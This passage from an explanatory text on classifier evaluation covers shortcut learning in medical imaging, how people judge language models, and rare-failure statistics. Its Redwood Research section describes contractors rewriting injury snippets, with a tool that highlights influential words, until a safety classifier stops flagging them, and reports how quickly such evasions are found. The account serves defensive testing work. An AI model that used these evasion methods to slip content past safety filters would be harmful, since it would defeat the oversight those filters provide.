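In another experiment, Ribeiro's team asked people to choose between two classifiers that sort texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One was trained on the original newsgroup posts, where authors' names and header lines reveal the label, and the other on a version with many of those clues removed. The first scored 94.0% on the original held-out test and 57.3% on religious websites, while the second scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Someone going by held-out accuracy would therefore choose the worse classifier, but people who saw explanations for six documents were good at picking the better one. Nobody in this experiment saw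 the predictions alone, but Ribeiro's team cites an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still did not notice the problem.

### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Snow is easy to see, and people know it isn't part of a wolf. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the viewer doesn't know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs. Each shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared in only one category of image. To test whether a model relied on a shortcut, they added it to images that the model had placed in other categories and counted how many switched to the shortcut's category. A model counted as relying on a shortcut if more than 85% switched,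 and as clean if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess dog-breed classifiers. They warned a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw only predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad marks the pixels the score is most sensitive to. TCAV measures how strongly a category depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example pictures. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

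| Shown to participants | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw only predictions gave the shortcut model a median rating of 4, whether or not they had been warned. Those who had been warned rated it above the clean model. Explanations lowered the median among unwarned participants to 3, a statistically significant drop. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants who used influence functions gave the clean model the same rating. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV clearly rejected the shortcut model, and TCAV can test for a shortcut only if someone has already thought of it.

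The team also compared the explanations by computer, on a scale where 1 means two images are identical. On hand X-rays from models that relied on the hospital tag, four pixel-marking methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal explanation that marks only the tag. When the models relied on the blurred background instead, the methods scored 0.13 to 0.21. The methods also produced false alarms. When a clean model processed X-rays with the tag, its explanations still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to one that attributed the prediction to the tag.

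The two studies can be reconciled. According to Adebayo and colleagues, people can use explanations that mark pixels to confirm a visible shortcut only if they look at an image that contains the shortcut and at the explanation for the category associated with it. The example of the husky misclassified as a wolf met both conditions, because the image contained snow and the explanation was for "wolf". The students were also asked how the classifier worked, which prompted them to look for a cue.

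*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanation methods can reveal an unknown shortcut if one compares the explanations from a model that uses it with those from a model that doesn't. This comparison helps rank explanation methods in a laboratory, but someone checking a deployed classifier rarely has a version known to be free of shortcuts.

### From one answer to the next

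People usually look at a few predictions to guess how a model will do on inputs they haven't seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured such guesses. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then could revise the estimate. The team collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the team concentrated on pairs that were likely to change it. A model fitted to the responses predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

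These guesses affect accuracy because people use a model where they expect it to succeed. Let h(x|f) be the share of use that people give to question x after seeing model f at work, and let t(x, f(x)) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy in use is then

Σ h(x|f) × t(x, f(x)).

A spot check can therefore create a distribution shift of its own, by changing the inputs that people choose to give the model.

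Vafa's team illustrates how a more capable model can do worse in use. One model can do only arithmetic, and a user who realises this asks it only arithmetic questions and gets right answers every time. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus. If the same user concludes that the second model can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

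The team tested whether this happens with real models by scoring eight of them against people's expectations. A correct answer scores b, the person's belief that the model would be right, and a wrong answer scores α(1 − b). The weight α represents a user who relies on the model only when b is at least the threshold α/(1 + α), so a larger α means a more cautious user. The team rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 scored best, with 0.569, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.466. At 99%, GPT-4 scored worst, with 0.379, and Alpaca scored best, with 0.392.

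Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, but GPT-4 scores only slightly worse than Alpaca. At the 99% threshold, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt that the model will answer correctly, measured on the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would give it roughly a 62% chance on those questions, compared with 61% for Alpaca. A small language model trained on the survey estimated these beliefs, and each score is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The stronger finding is that people expect too much of all eight models on the questions the models fail, and that GPT-4's greater ability did not correct this.

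Similar-looking questions can mislead people too. Llama-2 70B, another of the eight, correctly tracked which position one player held after a series of swaps in a football match, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this as an information problem, because a user who knows a model's average accuracy still cannot tell where its weak spots are. In the paper's model, a tool's usefulness depends partly on whether users can find those spots.

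### Expecting a model to fail where a person would

A few well-chosen questions reveal a lot about a student, because someone who can solve a hard equation can usually add two fractions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the same questions are a valid test of a language model only if it misunderstands things in the ways that people do.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that questions hard for people are also hard for AI. They gave 414 school mathematics questions to ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. Whether ChatGPT answered a question correctly was not correlated with how hard people found it. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions people find hard. They also lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy question than when it failed a hard one.

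Experience did not remove the error in a further experiment, where participants repeatedly chose whether a person or the AI should attempt a question and saw whether their choice succeeded. People got 78% of the easy set right and 23% of the hard set, while the AI got 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard set. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants chose the AI for both sets when it had a name and a humanlike style of answering, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box".

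The assumption can also make people reject a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with a parenting chatbot that gave mostly very useful answers. They showed parents answers that were equally useless but differed in how reasonable the misunderstanding seemed. For example, if a parent asks about car-seat brands, advice on where to install a car seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Of the participants who saw the less reasonable mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

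Later evidence is mixed. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people's predictions of an AI's choices were closer to humans' choices than to the AI's. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues found little sign of the effect on people's willingness to use a tool. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five failures on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

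The number of failures affected average bids, which were 27, 24 and 21 cents, but less than one might expect. In this game, a tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 45 cents per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write the prompts themselves and may have doubted their ability. Anthis and colleagues suggest that unusual errors may bother people less when the pattern is easy to learn, as it was in this experiment.

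### Which examples people look at

People tend to check the examples that are easiest to get. At Hospital A, those might be the flagged scans, because radiologists have to read them anyway. Someone who checked only the flagged scans in the held-out test might be reassured that 72 of the 90 showed cancer, but would see none of the 28 missed cancers, which were all among the 910 cleared scans. Likewise, a radiologist in the Swiss screening programme who checked only Siemens images could not have noticed the low scores on Philips images.

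People often test language models on tasks from their own work. This makes sense if they want a model for that work, but the results may not apply to anyone else. Itzhak and colleagues simulated this practice by rewriting coding problems for different kinds of user and having language models judge the answers from that user's point of view. In a comparison of GPT-5.1 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B for a beginner, the win rate rose from 3% on the original prompts to 77% on the personalised ones. Rewriting the prompts without personalising them gave 6%. Personalisation therefore changed which model was preferred, although the judges were not real users.

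Small samples add to the problem. A classifier that gets a quarter of its inputs wrong will classify ten random inputs correctly about once in 18 tries, and a person who sees only those ten has no reason to check more.

Ribeiro's team proposed a better way to choose which predictions to inspect. Their method explains a large batch of predictions and records W_ij, the weight of feature j in the explanation of example i. The importance of a feature is I_j = √(Σ_i |W_ij|). The method then picks a small set of examples whose explanations cover features with as much total importance as possible, counting each feature only once. In the experiment with religious texts, people identified the better classifier more often with these examples than with random ones. However, the method can only choose from the inputs it is given, so a batch from Hospital A won't show people how the classifier handles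 scans from Hospital B.

### Turning a suspicion into a test

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers often discover shortcuts by chance or intuition. It argues that an explanation should count as an evaluation only if it makes a claim that a test could disprove, gives the same result when repeated, and predicts behaviour on new inputs. By that standard, the impression that the classifier is using the snow is a useful start but still needs a test.

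*UNMASK* (2026) describes a test for whether a text classifier relies on a suspected cue, and it works equally well for the husky and wolf classifier. The test uses examples where the cue is present but suggests the wrong label, which here are huskies in snow. It compares the share of them that the classifier calls wolves with the share for huskies without snow. Suppose the figures are 30 of 50 and 5 of 50, or 60% and 10%. The pooled share is 35%, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = 0.095. The gap of 0.50 is more than five standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. The test needs labelled examples of the unusual combination, and it can only examine cues that someone already suspects.

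## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

A shortcut in a medical image can be much harder to see than snow behind a wolf. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems to test whether a pneumonia classifier trained at some hospitals would work at another. Researchers still cite this study and a 2020 study of COVID-19 detectors as standard examples of shortcuts in medicine, although both studies tested networks that are now old.

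### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 112,120 images, Mount Sinai in New York supplied 42,396 and a network in Indiana supplied 3,807. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Zech and colleagues think this is probably because most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which are used for patients too unstable to move, and because the hospital's labelling software counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

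The team trained one classifier on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives each classifier's AUC on images outside its training set.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

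A developer who trained on both would report a held-out AUC of 0.931, but the same classifier scored 0.815 in Indiana. With thresholds set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases in each test set, it wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia in the pooled test set and 77% in Indiana. The Indiana set has only 39 pneumonia cases, so the AUC there could plausibly be from 0.745 to 0.885, which is still well below 0.931.

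Training a classifier on images from both hospital systems hardly helped it on images from either one alone. The joint classifier scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images, against 0.802 for the classifier trained only on Mount Sinai images, and it did slightly worse than the NIH classifier on NIH images. Its advantage appeared only when the test mixed images from both systems.

The reason is that AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. If the test images have the same pneumonia rates as the full collections, about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. A program that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these right. It gets half credit for the 25% of pairs that come from a single hospital system and gets the remaining 2% wrong, so its AUC is about 0.73 + 0.25/2 = 0.86. Zech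 and colleagues tried such a program, which ignored the images, and it scored 0.861. By the same arithmetic, the joint classifier must have ranked about 98% of the pairs from different hospital systems correctly.

### Recognising the hospital

A classifier can use this difference in disease rates only if it can tell from an image where it was taken. The team trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that differences in scanning, image processing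 or file compression could leave these clues.

The risk remains even when a classifier is trained at a single hospital. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different makers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, with air showing as white. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand.

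The pneumonia classifier might not have used the hospital as a cue, even though another network could detect it. To test this, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the two hospital systems differed.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on both, pooled | AUC in Indiana |
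|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the hospital was useless as a cue, and the classifier did about equally well on the pooled test and in Indiana. It did better on the pooled test as the rates became more unequal. This is good evidence that the classifiers learned to use the hospital as a cue. The evidence that this also made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because the 95% intervals for the Indiana scores are wide and overlap.

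### COVID-19 detectors with a perfect cue

In early 2020, several teams reported accurate COVID-19 detectors trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any difference between the two sources, however irrelevant, predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector to find out what it had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 images from scientific papers and websites with negatives from the NIH collection. For a fairer test, they made a second dataset of images from the region around Valencia in Spain, although the positives came from more hospitals than the negatives and from a different period.

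Each detector had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from its own dataset. On images from the other dataset, DeGrave and colleagues measured 0.76 for one detector and 0.70 for the second. Guessing gives 0.5, so each detector lost about half or more of its advantage over guessing. Simpler models showed the same drop. The team also considered whether the task had changed, because images chosen for publication may show clearer signs of disease than images labelled by a laboratory test. They relabelled the Spanish images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

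Maps of the most influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. To test the markers, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative image and measured the change in the detector's output in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of COVID-19. In the negative image, the swap raised the log odds from −13.86 to −0.01, which takes p from about one in a million to about 50%. In the positive image, the swap lowered the log odds from 10.00 to 4.37, but p stayed above 98%, so other features must have supported the prediction.

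Any change to an image might change a network's score, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only 4 of them raised the negative image's score as much as the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score as much. The shoulders tended to be in the top corners of the positive images. Moving them there in a negative image also raised its score more than nearly all random patches did.

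According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable models for reading chest X-rays, and shortcuts were a major reason.

### Why a held-out test misses the shortcut

Suppose a cue agrees with the label in a share a of the images. Let A₁ be the classifier's accuracy on those images and A₀ its accuracy on the rest, where the cue points to the wrong answer. Its overall accuracy is

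a × A₁ + (1 − a) × A₀.

The fault escapes notice in four steps:

1. Developers collect data in which the cue nearly always agrees with the label, say with a = 0.98.
2. They split the data at random, so a is about 0.98 in both the training set and the held-out test.
3. Training favours whatever reduces errors on the training set. The cue alone gives the right answer for 98% of the images, and a large network can memorise the exceptions.
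4. In the held-out test, A₀ counts for only 2% of the score. If A₁ is 100% and A₀ is 10%, the classifier scores 98.2%.

At a new hospital where the cue has nothing to do with the disease, a is 0.5 and accuracy falls to 55%.

Delzer and Bender (2026) obtained almost exactly these figures with a real network in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*. They used microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, whose images have different colour casts. They arranged the data so that 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the cancer samples from the other. The network was 99.0% accurate on 200 validation images, the kind developers use to choose between versions of a model. Its accuracy was 55.3% on a balanced test, with equal numbers of each combination of hospital and diagnosis, and 9.2% on the worst of the four combinations.

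### Three checks and what they need

**Testing at a second site** requires labelled images from a hospital that contributed no training data, with enough cases of the disease to give a precise result. It revealed the fault in both X-ray studies, but it can miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so some of the detectors' remaining accuracy on outside data may have come from these cues. Zech and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which a classifier can score well at every hospital by detecting the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. It would then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

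**Measuring accuracy by subgroup** would expose the chest-tube shortcut if someone tested separately on collapsed lungs without tubes. This requires a label for the suspected cue as well as for the disease, but sometimes the cue label is already available. Zech's team knew which hospital system each image came from, and the joint classifier's separate scores of 0.805 and 0.733 were a much better guide to its performance in Indiana than the pooled 0.931.

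The most informative combinations are rare. Delzer and Bender's validation set had only two images in each of the small groups. The network's only two errors were both in one of these groups, so its accuracy there was 0%. That was a correct warning, but few people would act on two images. Measuring a subgroup's accuracy to within 10 percentage points takes up to about 96 images. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the data, finding 96 means labelling about 9,600 randomly chosen images, unless there is an easier way to find the rare ones.

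A tester can **edit the suspected cue** and leave the rest of the image unchanged, as DeGrave's team did with the markers. This test measures the change in the classifier's output, so it doesn't require disease labels. It does require a suspected cue, a realistic edit and a comparison with irrelevant edits. A negative result rules out only the edited cue. For example, removing a marker would leave the other traces of the hospital that Zech's team found across the image.

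With labelled data, the same method can also measure how much a cue affects accuracy. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using data in which the name Morgan Freeman was associated with positive reviews and Adam Sandler with negative ones. They tested it on three versions of each review and compared it with a second classifier, trained by a method that penalises cues whose link to the label varies between parts of the training data.

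| Version of the review | Ordinary training | Training against unstable cues |
|---|---|---|
| Name agrees with the label | 0.870 | 0.726 |
| No added name | 0.759 | 0.716 |
| Name disagrees with the label | 0.574 | 0.671 |
| Pooled score | 0.739 | 0.704 |

The ordinary classifier's pooled score is only 0.02 lower with the names than without them, because what it gains from helpful names makes up for much of what it loses from misleading ones. But swapping one actor's name for the other lowers its accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. Someone who compared only the pooled scores would choose it over the classifier that depends much less on the names. The second classifier is less accurate on unedited reviews, though, so it is the better choice only if misleading names are common enough in deployment.

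### Shortcuts in newer models

Newer networks still pick up hospital markings. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a network that divides an image into patches and weights them using 144 components called attention heads. On 62% of 200 COVID-19 X-rays and 79% of 200 NIH ones, one head gave the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text, more than twice as much weight as the centre. The network was first trained on ordinary photographs. After further training on chest X-rays, 121 of 123 affected images were still affected.

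The study also shows that edits need care, because a plain grey patch placed over the text attracted the head's attention. When the researchers filled the area with realistic tissue texture instead, attention to the lungs rose by 52% in the affected images and hardly changed in the others.

However, switching off this head in a diagnostic classifier changed about 5% of predictions on both affected and unaffected images. Switching off all three suspicious heads changed 9.8% of predictions on affected images and 11.7% on unaffected ones. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components also carry the text signal, so tests of the output cannot detect it. But the results would look the same if the classifier processed the text and its diagnoses hardly depended on it. Removing the text and checking whether diagnoses change would be a more direct test than measuring attention.

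Foundation models, which are large networks that developers adapt to many tasks, can also hold information that their predictions don't use. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that being able to read the hospital from a model's internal features doesn't show that its predictions use that information. It describes an experiment in which a researcher removed much of the hospital information from a model for tissue images. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the disease predictions needed little of the removed information. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that the scanning site can be read from the features of brain-scan models even before training, so finding it there afterwards doesn't show that training put it there.

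General image models have shortcuts too. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues started with 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and looked for errors caused by a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. To confirm each one, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, and kept the question if accuracy differed by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models. This left 124 cues. o4-mini did best of the 15 models tested on generated images with misleading cues, with 51% accuracy, compared with 82% on ordinary questions. Because the team selected cues that fooled models, the results show that such shortcuts exist but not how often they cause errors. Newer models have since replaced those in the study.

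Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its accuracy on the original 124 questions from 16% to 42%, about the level of guessing. Training a smaller model on the generated images worked better. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 78% on types of cue it had not been trained on, but its overall performance fell by about 14%.

### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

Editing and subgroup tests require someone to suspect a cue first, and a person looking at the images may not guess which cue the classifier uses. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) therefore calls for methods that can also find shortcuts people can't see.

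Developers can search the data for shortcuts before training a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each test for one irrelevant property, such as image sharpness. If a network can separate COVID-19 images from the rest, a classifier could use that property as a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. This result covers only the properties that the networks test for.

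Another approach is to search the trained classifier for the cues it uses. A method called SpRAy maps the influential pixels in each image and groups similar maps, so images classified by the same cue should end up together. Delzer and Bender tried it on nine versions of their datasets. On four, including the tissue images described above, it didn't separate the images by cue well enough to be useful. Some of the others needed so much tuning that the researchers doubted that someone who didn't already know the cue could have repeated the result.

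The most promising recent result comes from Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and automated the search for misleading ones in a chest X-ray classifier. They then trained the classifier to minimise

task error + λ × E[ν²],

where ν measures how much the output responds to the misleading feature and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Accuracy on the worst subgroup rose to about the highest level attainable. But this was a test with a known misleading cue, so the researchers could check whether the search had found the right feature. At a hospital where nobody knows the cue, someone would still have to confirm the finding with labelled subgroups or edited images.

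## A classifier for injuries in stories: what a random sample can and cannot show

A tester can find a fault that nobody suspected by drawing inputs at random from those the classifier receives, determining their correct labels and counting the classifier's mistakes. Random selection avoids one of the biases of a casual spot check, but a small sample can easily miss a rare failure.

### When a sample contains no errors

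Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of p. The chance that n independent random checks find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. They wanted to remind them that an operation with no disasters so far may still be dangerous.

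| Random checks, all correct | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Chance of meeting a failure that occurs once in 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

The last column is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. Someone who makes 50 checks has about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing the rare failure, but at a million inputs a day, a system would produce about 100 such failures.

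The limit applies to the underlying error rate, not to the number of errors in the next batch. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) points out that people have wrongly treated 3 as an upper limit on the number of future events. If the error rate is 1%, the next 300 inputs will contain four or more errors about 35% of the time.

As with the held-out test, the limit holds only for the distribution the sample came from, so a clean sample from January doesn't show how well the classifier will work with a scanner that Hospital A installs in March. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

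### Two misses in 2,447

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to build a system that would almost never make one particular kind of mistake. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a task that people can easily judge, continuing a story without injuring anyone in it. A language model trained on fan fiction took three sentences and generated a fourth. A classifier then scored the result for injury, and if the score was too high, the system discarded the new sentence and generated another. Anything at least as bad as a cut or bruise counted as an injury, including illness and death. A missed injury represented the kind of catastrophe that a more powerful system must never cause.

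The team set the threshold at about 0.2%, so the system discarded a sentence even when the classifier's estimated probability of injury was very low. The final version rejected 24.5% of harmless continuations, and only about 9% of what it rejected was injurious. This hardly affected the quality of the stories. When people compared filtered and unfiltered continuations, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. So many false alarms are acceptable in a story generator, because it can always try another sentence, but they would be acceptable in few other uses of a classifier. A breast-screening service, for example, can't recall a quarter of its healthy patients.

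For the test, the team collected 100,033 new snippets, each with three sentences and a proposed continuation. Two people labelled each snippet, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 2,447 of the snippets (2.4%) to be injurious, and the final classifier missed 2 of these, a false negative rate of 0.08%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01% to 0.30%, so the true rate was still uncertain by a factor of 30 after more than 200,000 human judgments.

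A spot check of 100 random snippets would have revealed almost nothing about how often the classifier misses injuries. On average, the sample would contain 2.4 injurious snippets, with an 8% chance of containing none. If it contained two and the classifier caught both, the 95% upper limit on the false negative rate would be 1 − √0.05, or 78%. The classifier could therefore label all 100 snippets correctly and still miss three-quarters of injuries overall.

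*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) explains the same problem for software that scans AI agents' transcripts for violations. The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends only on the number of labelled true cases, and a random sample contains few of these when violations are rare. To show that the injury classifier misses fewer than 1% of injuries, a tester would need to label about 12,000 random snippets to find about 300 with injuries, and the classifier would have to catch every one. Showing that it misses fewer than 0.1% would take more than 120,000 random snippets.

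### How labels affect the count

With so few misses, the labels matter as much as the size of the sample. Both of the final classifier's misses were borderline. In one, a character remarks that a friend didn't look so good the last time they met, which might mean he was ill, injured or just drunk. The other implies a past death. If neither counts as an injury, the classifier missed none of 2,445, and the 95% upper limit falls to 0.12%. But the classifier also passed about 74,000 snippets that the labellers considered harmless, and if they overlooked injuries in a few of those, the number of misses would multiply.

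Labelling errors can also distort estimates of how common a rare category is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a case in which 0.1% of items break a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Among 100,000 items, the labeller would flag about 100 correctly and 100 wrongly, so the measured rate would be about twice the real one.

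Readers of the stories care about a slightly different figure, the share of accepted sentences that contain an injury. Counting misses among the accepted test snippets would probably underestimate this share, because the system tries again after every rejection. In a violent scene it may need dozens of attempts, and each one is another chance for the classifier to miss an injury. Ziegler's team therefore gave more weight to stories in which the classifier rejected most continuations. They estimated that 2.2 in 100,000 accepted sentences were injurious, with a 95% interval from 0 to 5.6.

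The team warned that this interval was probably too narrow. They had calculated it with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data already collected, so it can't account for a rare failure that the test didn't include. A single failure in a heavily weighted story could raise the estimate a lot.

### Choosing which inputs to label

A tester can often get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by sampling some inputs more heavily than others. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that plain random sampling is right on average, but that its estimates vary widely when errors are rare. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the inputs into groups, for example by the classifier's score, and draws a random sample from each. If group j contains N_j of the N inputs, and the tester finds e_j errors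 among n_j labelled ones, the estimated error rate is

Σ (N_j/N) × (e_j/n_j).

The weights N_j/N correct for the uneven sampling, so the tester can use most of the labels on groups where errors are likely. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests this method on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages, which are rare in the bank's records. The researchers drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten groups and repeated this 1,000 times. Stratified and plain random samples gave the same average sensitivity, about 95%, but stratifying reduced the spread of the estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

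Grouping inputs by score before sampling works less well for cases that a classifier misses with high confidence. These cases fall among the inputs with the lowest scores, which are usually the largest group and the one where a tester expects the fewest errors. If the tester labels 60 of 90,000 such inputs, each miss found adds 1,500 to the estimated total, and the sample could easily contain no misses by chance even if the group has some.

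### Searching for failures on purpose

To learn whether failures exist, rather than how common they are, testers can search for them deliberately. Redwood's contractors edited snippets describing injuries until the classifier no longer flagged them. They did this both with and without a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested changes. The team retrained the classifier on nearly 19,000 examples from earlier rounds of these attacks, including automatic paraphrases, and measured how long it then took to find a new failure. The table gives average times, with 95% intervals in brackets.

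| | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Someone reading random snippets would have to read about 50,000 to find one miss, which would take about 140 hours at ten seconds per snippet. Directed search also showed a difference between the original and retrained classifiers that the random test was not sensitive enough to detect. In the random test, each classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious snippets.

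Searching for failures by editing snippets doesn't measure the failure rate, because the edited snippets don't come from the distribution of inputs the classifier receives in use. The time needed to find a failure also depends on who is searching. Most of the contractors' examples were indirect or ambiguous, while a researcher using the same tool found a passage with an unmistakable death after about an hour.

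The team later said that its first announcement had been too positive and regretted giving a misleading impression. The researchers had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and they concluded that they had fallen well short. Random samples still contained failures, retraining had not made these any rarer, and blatant failures remained. After publication, one of the researchers constructed another blatant failure in about 40 minutes, and the classifier gave it only a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

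The researchers also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' edits. That would slow similar attacks without making the classifier much safer elsewhere. Even so, at an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted edits in a validation set, although most of them described injuries. The researchers didn't conclude that the approach was hopeless, partly because they had used small models and had rarely retrained them during the search.

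### Extrapolating to deployment scale

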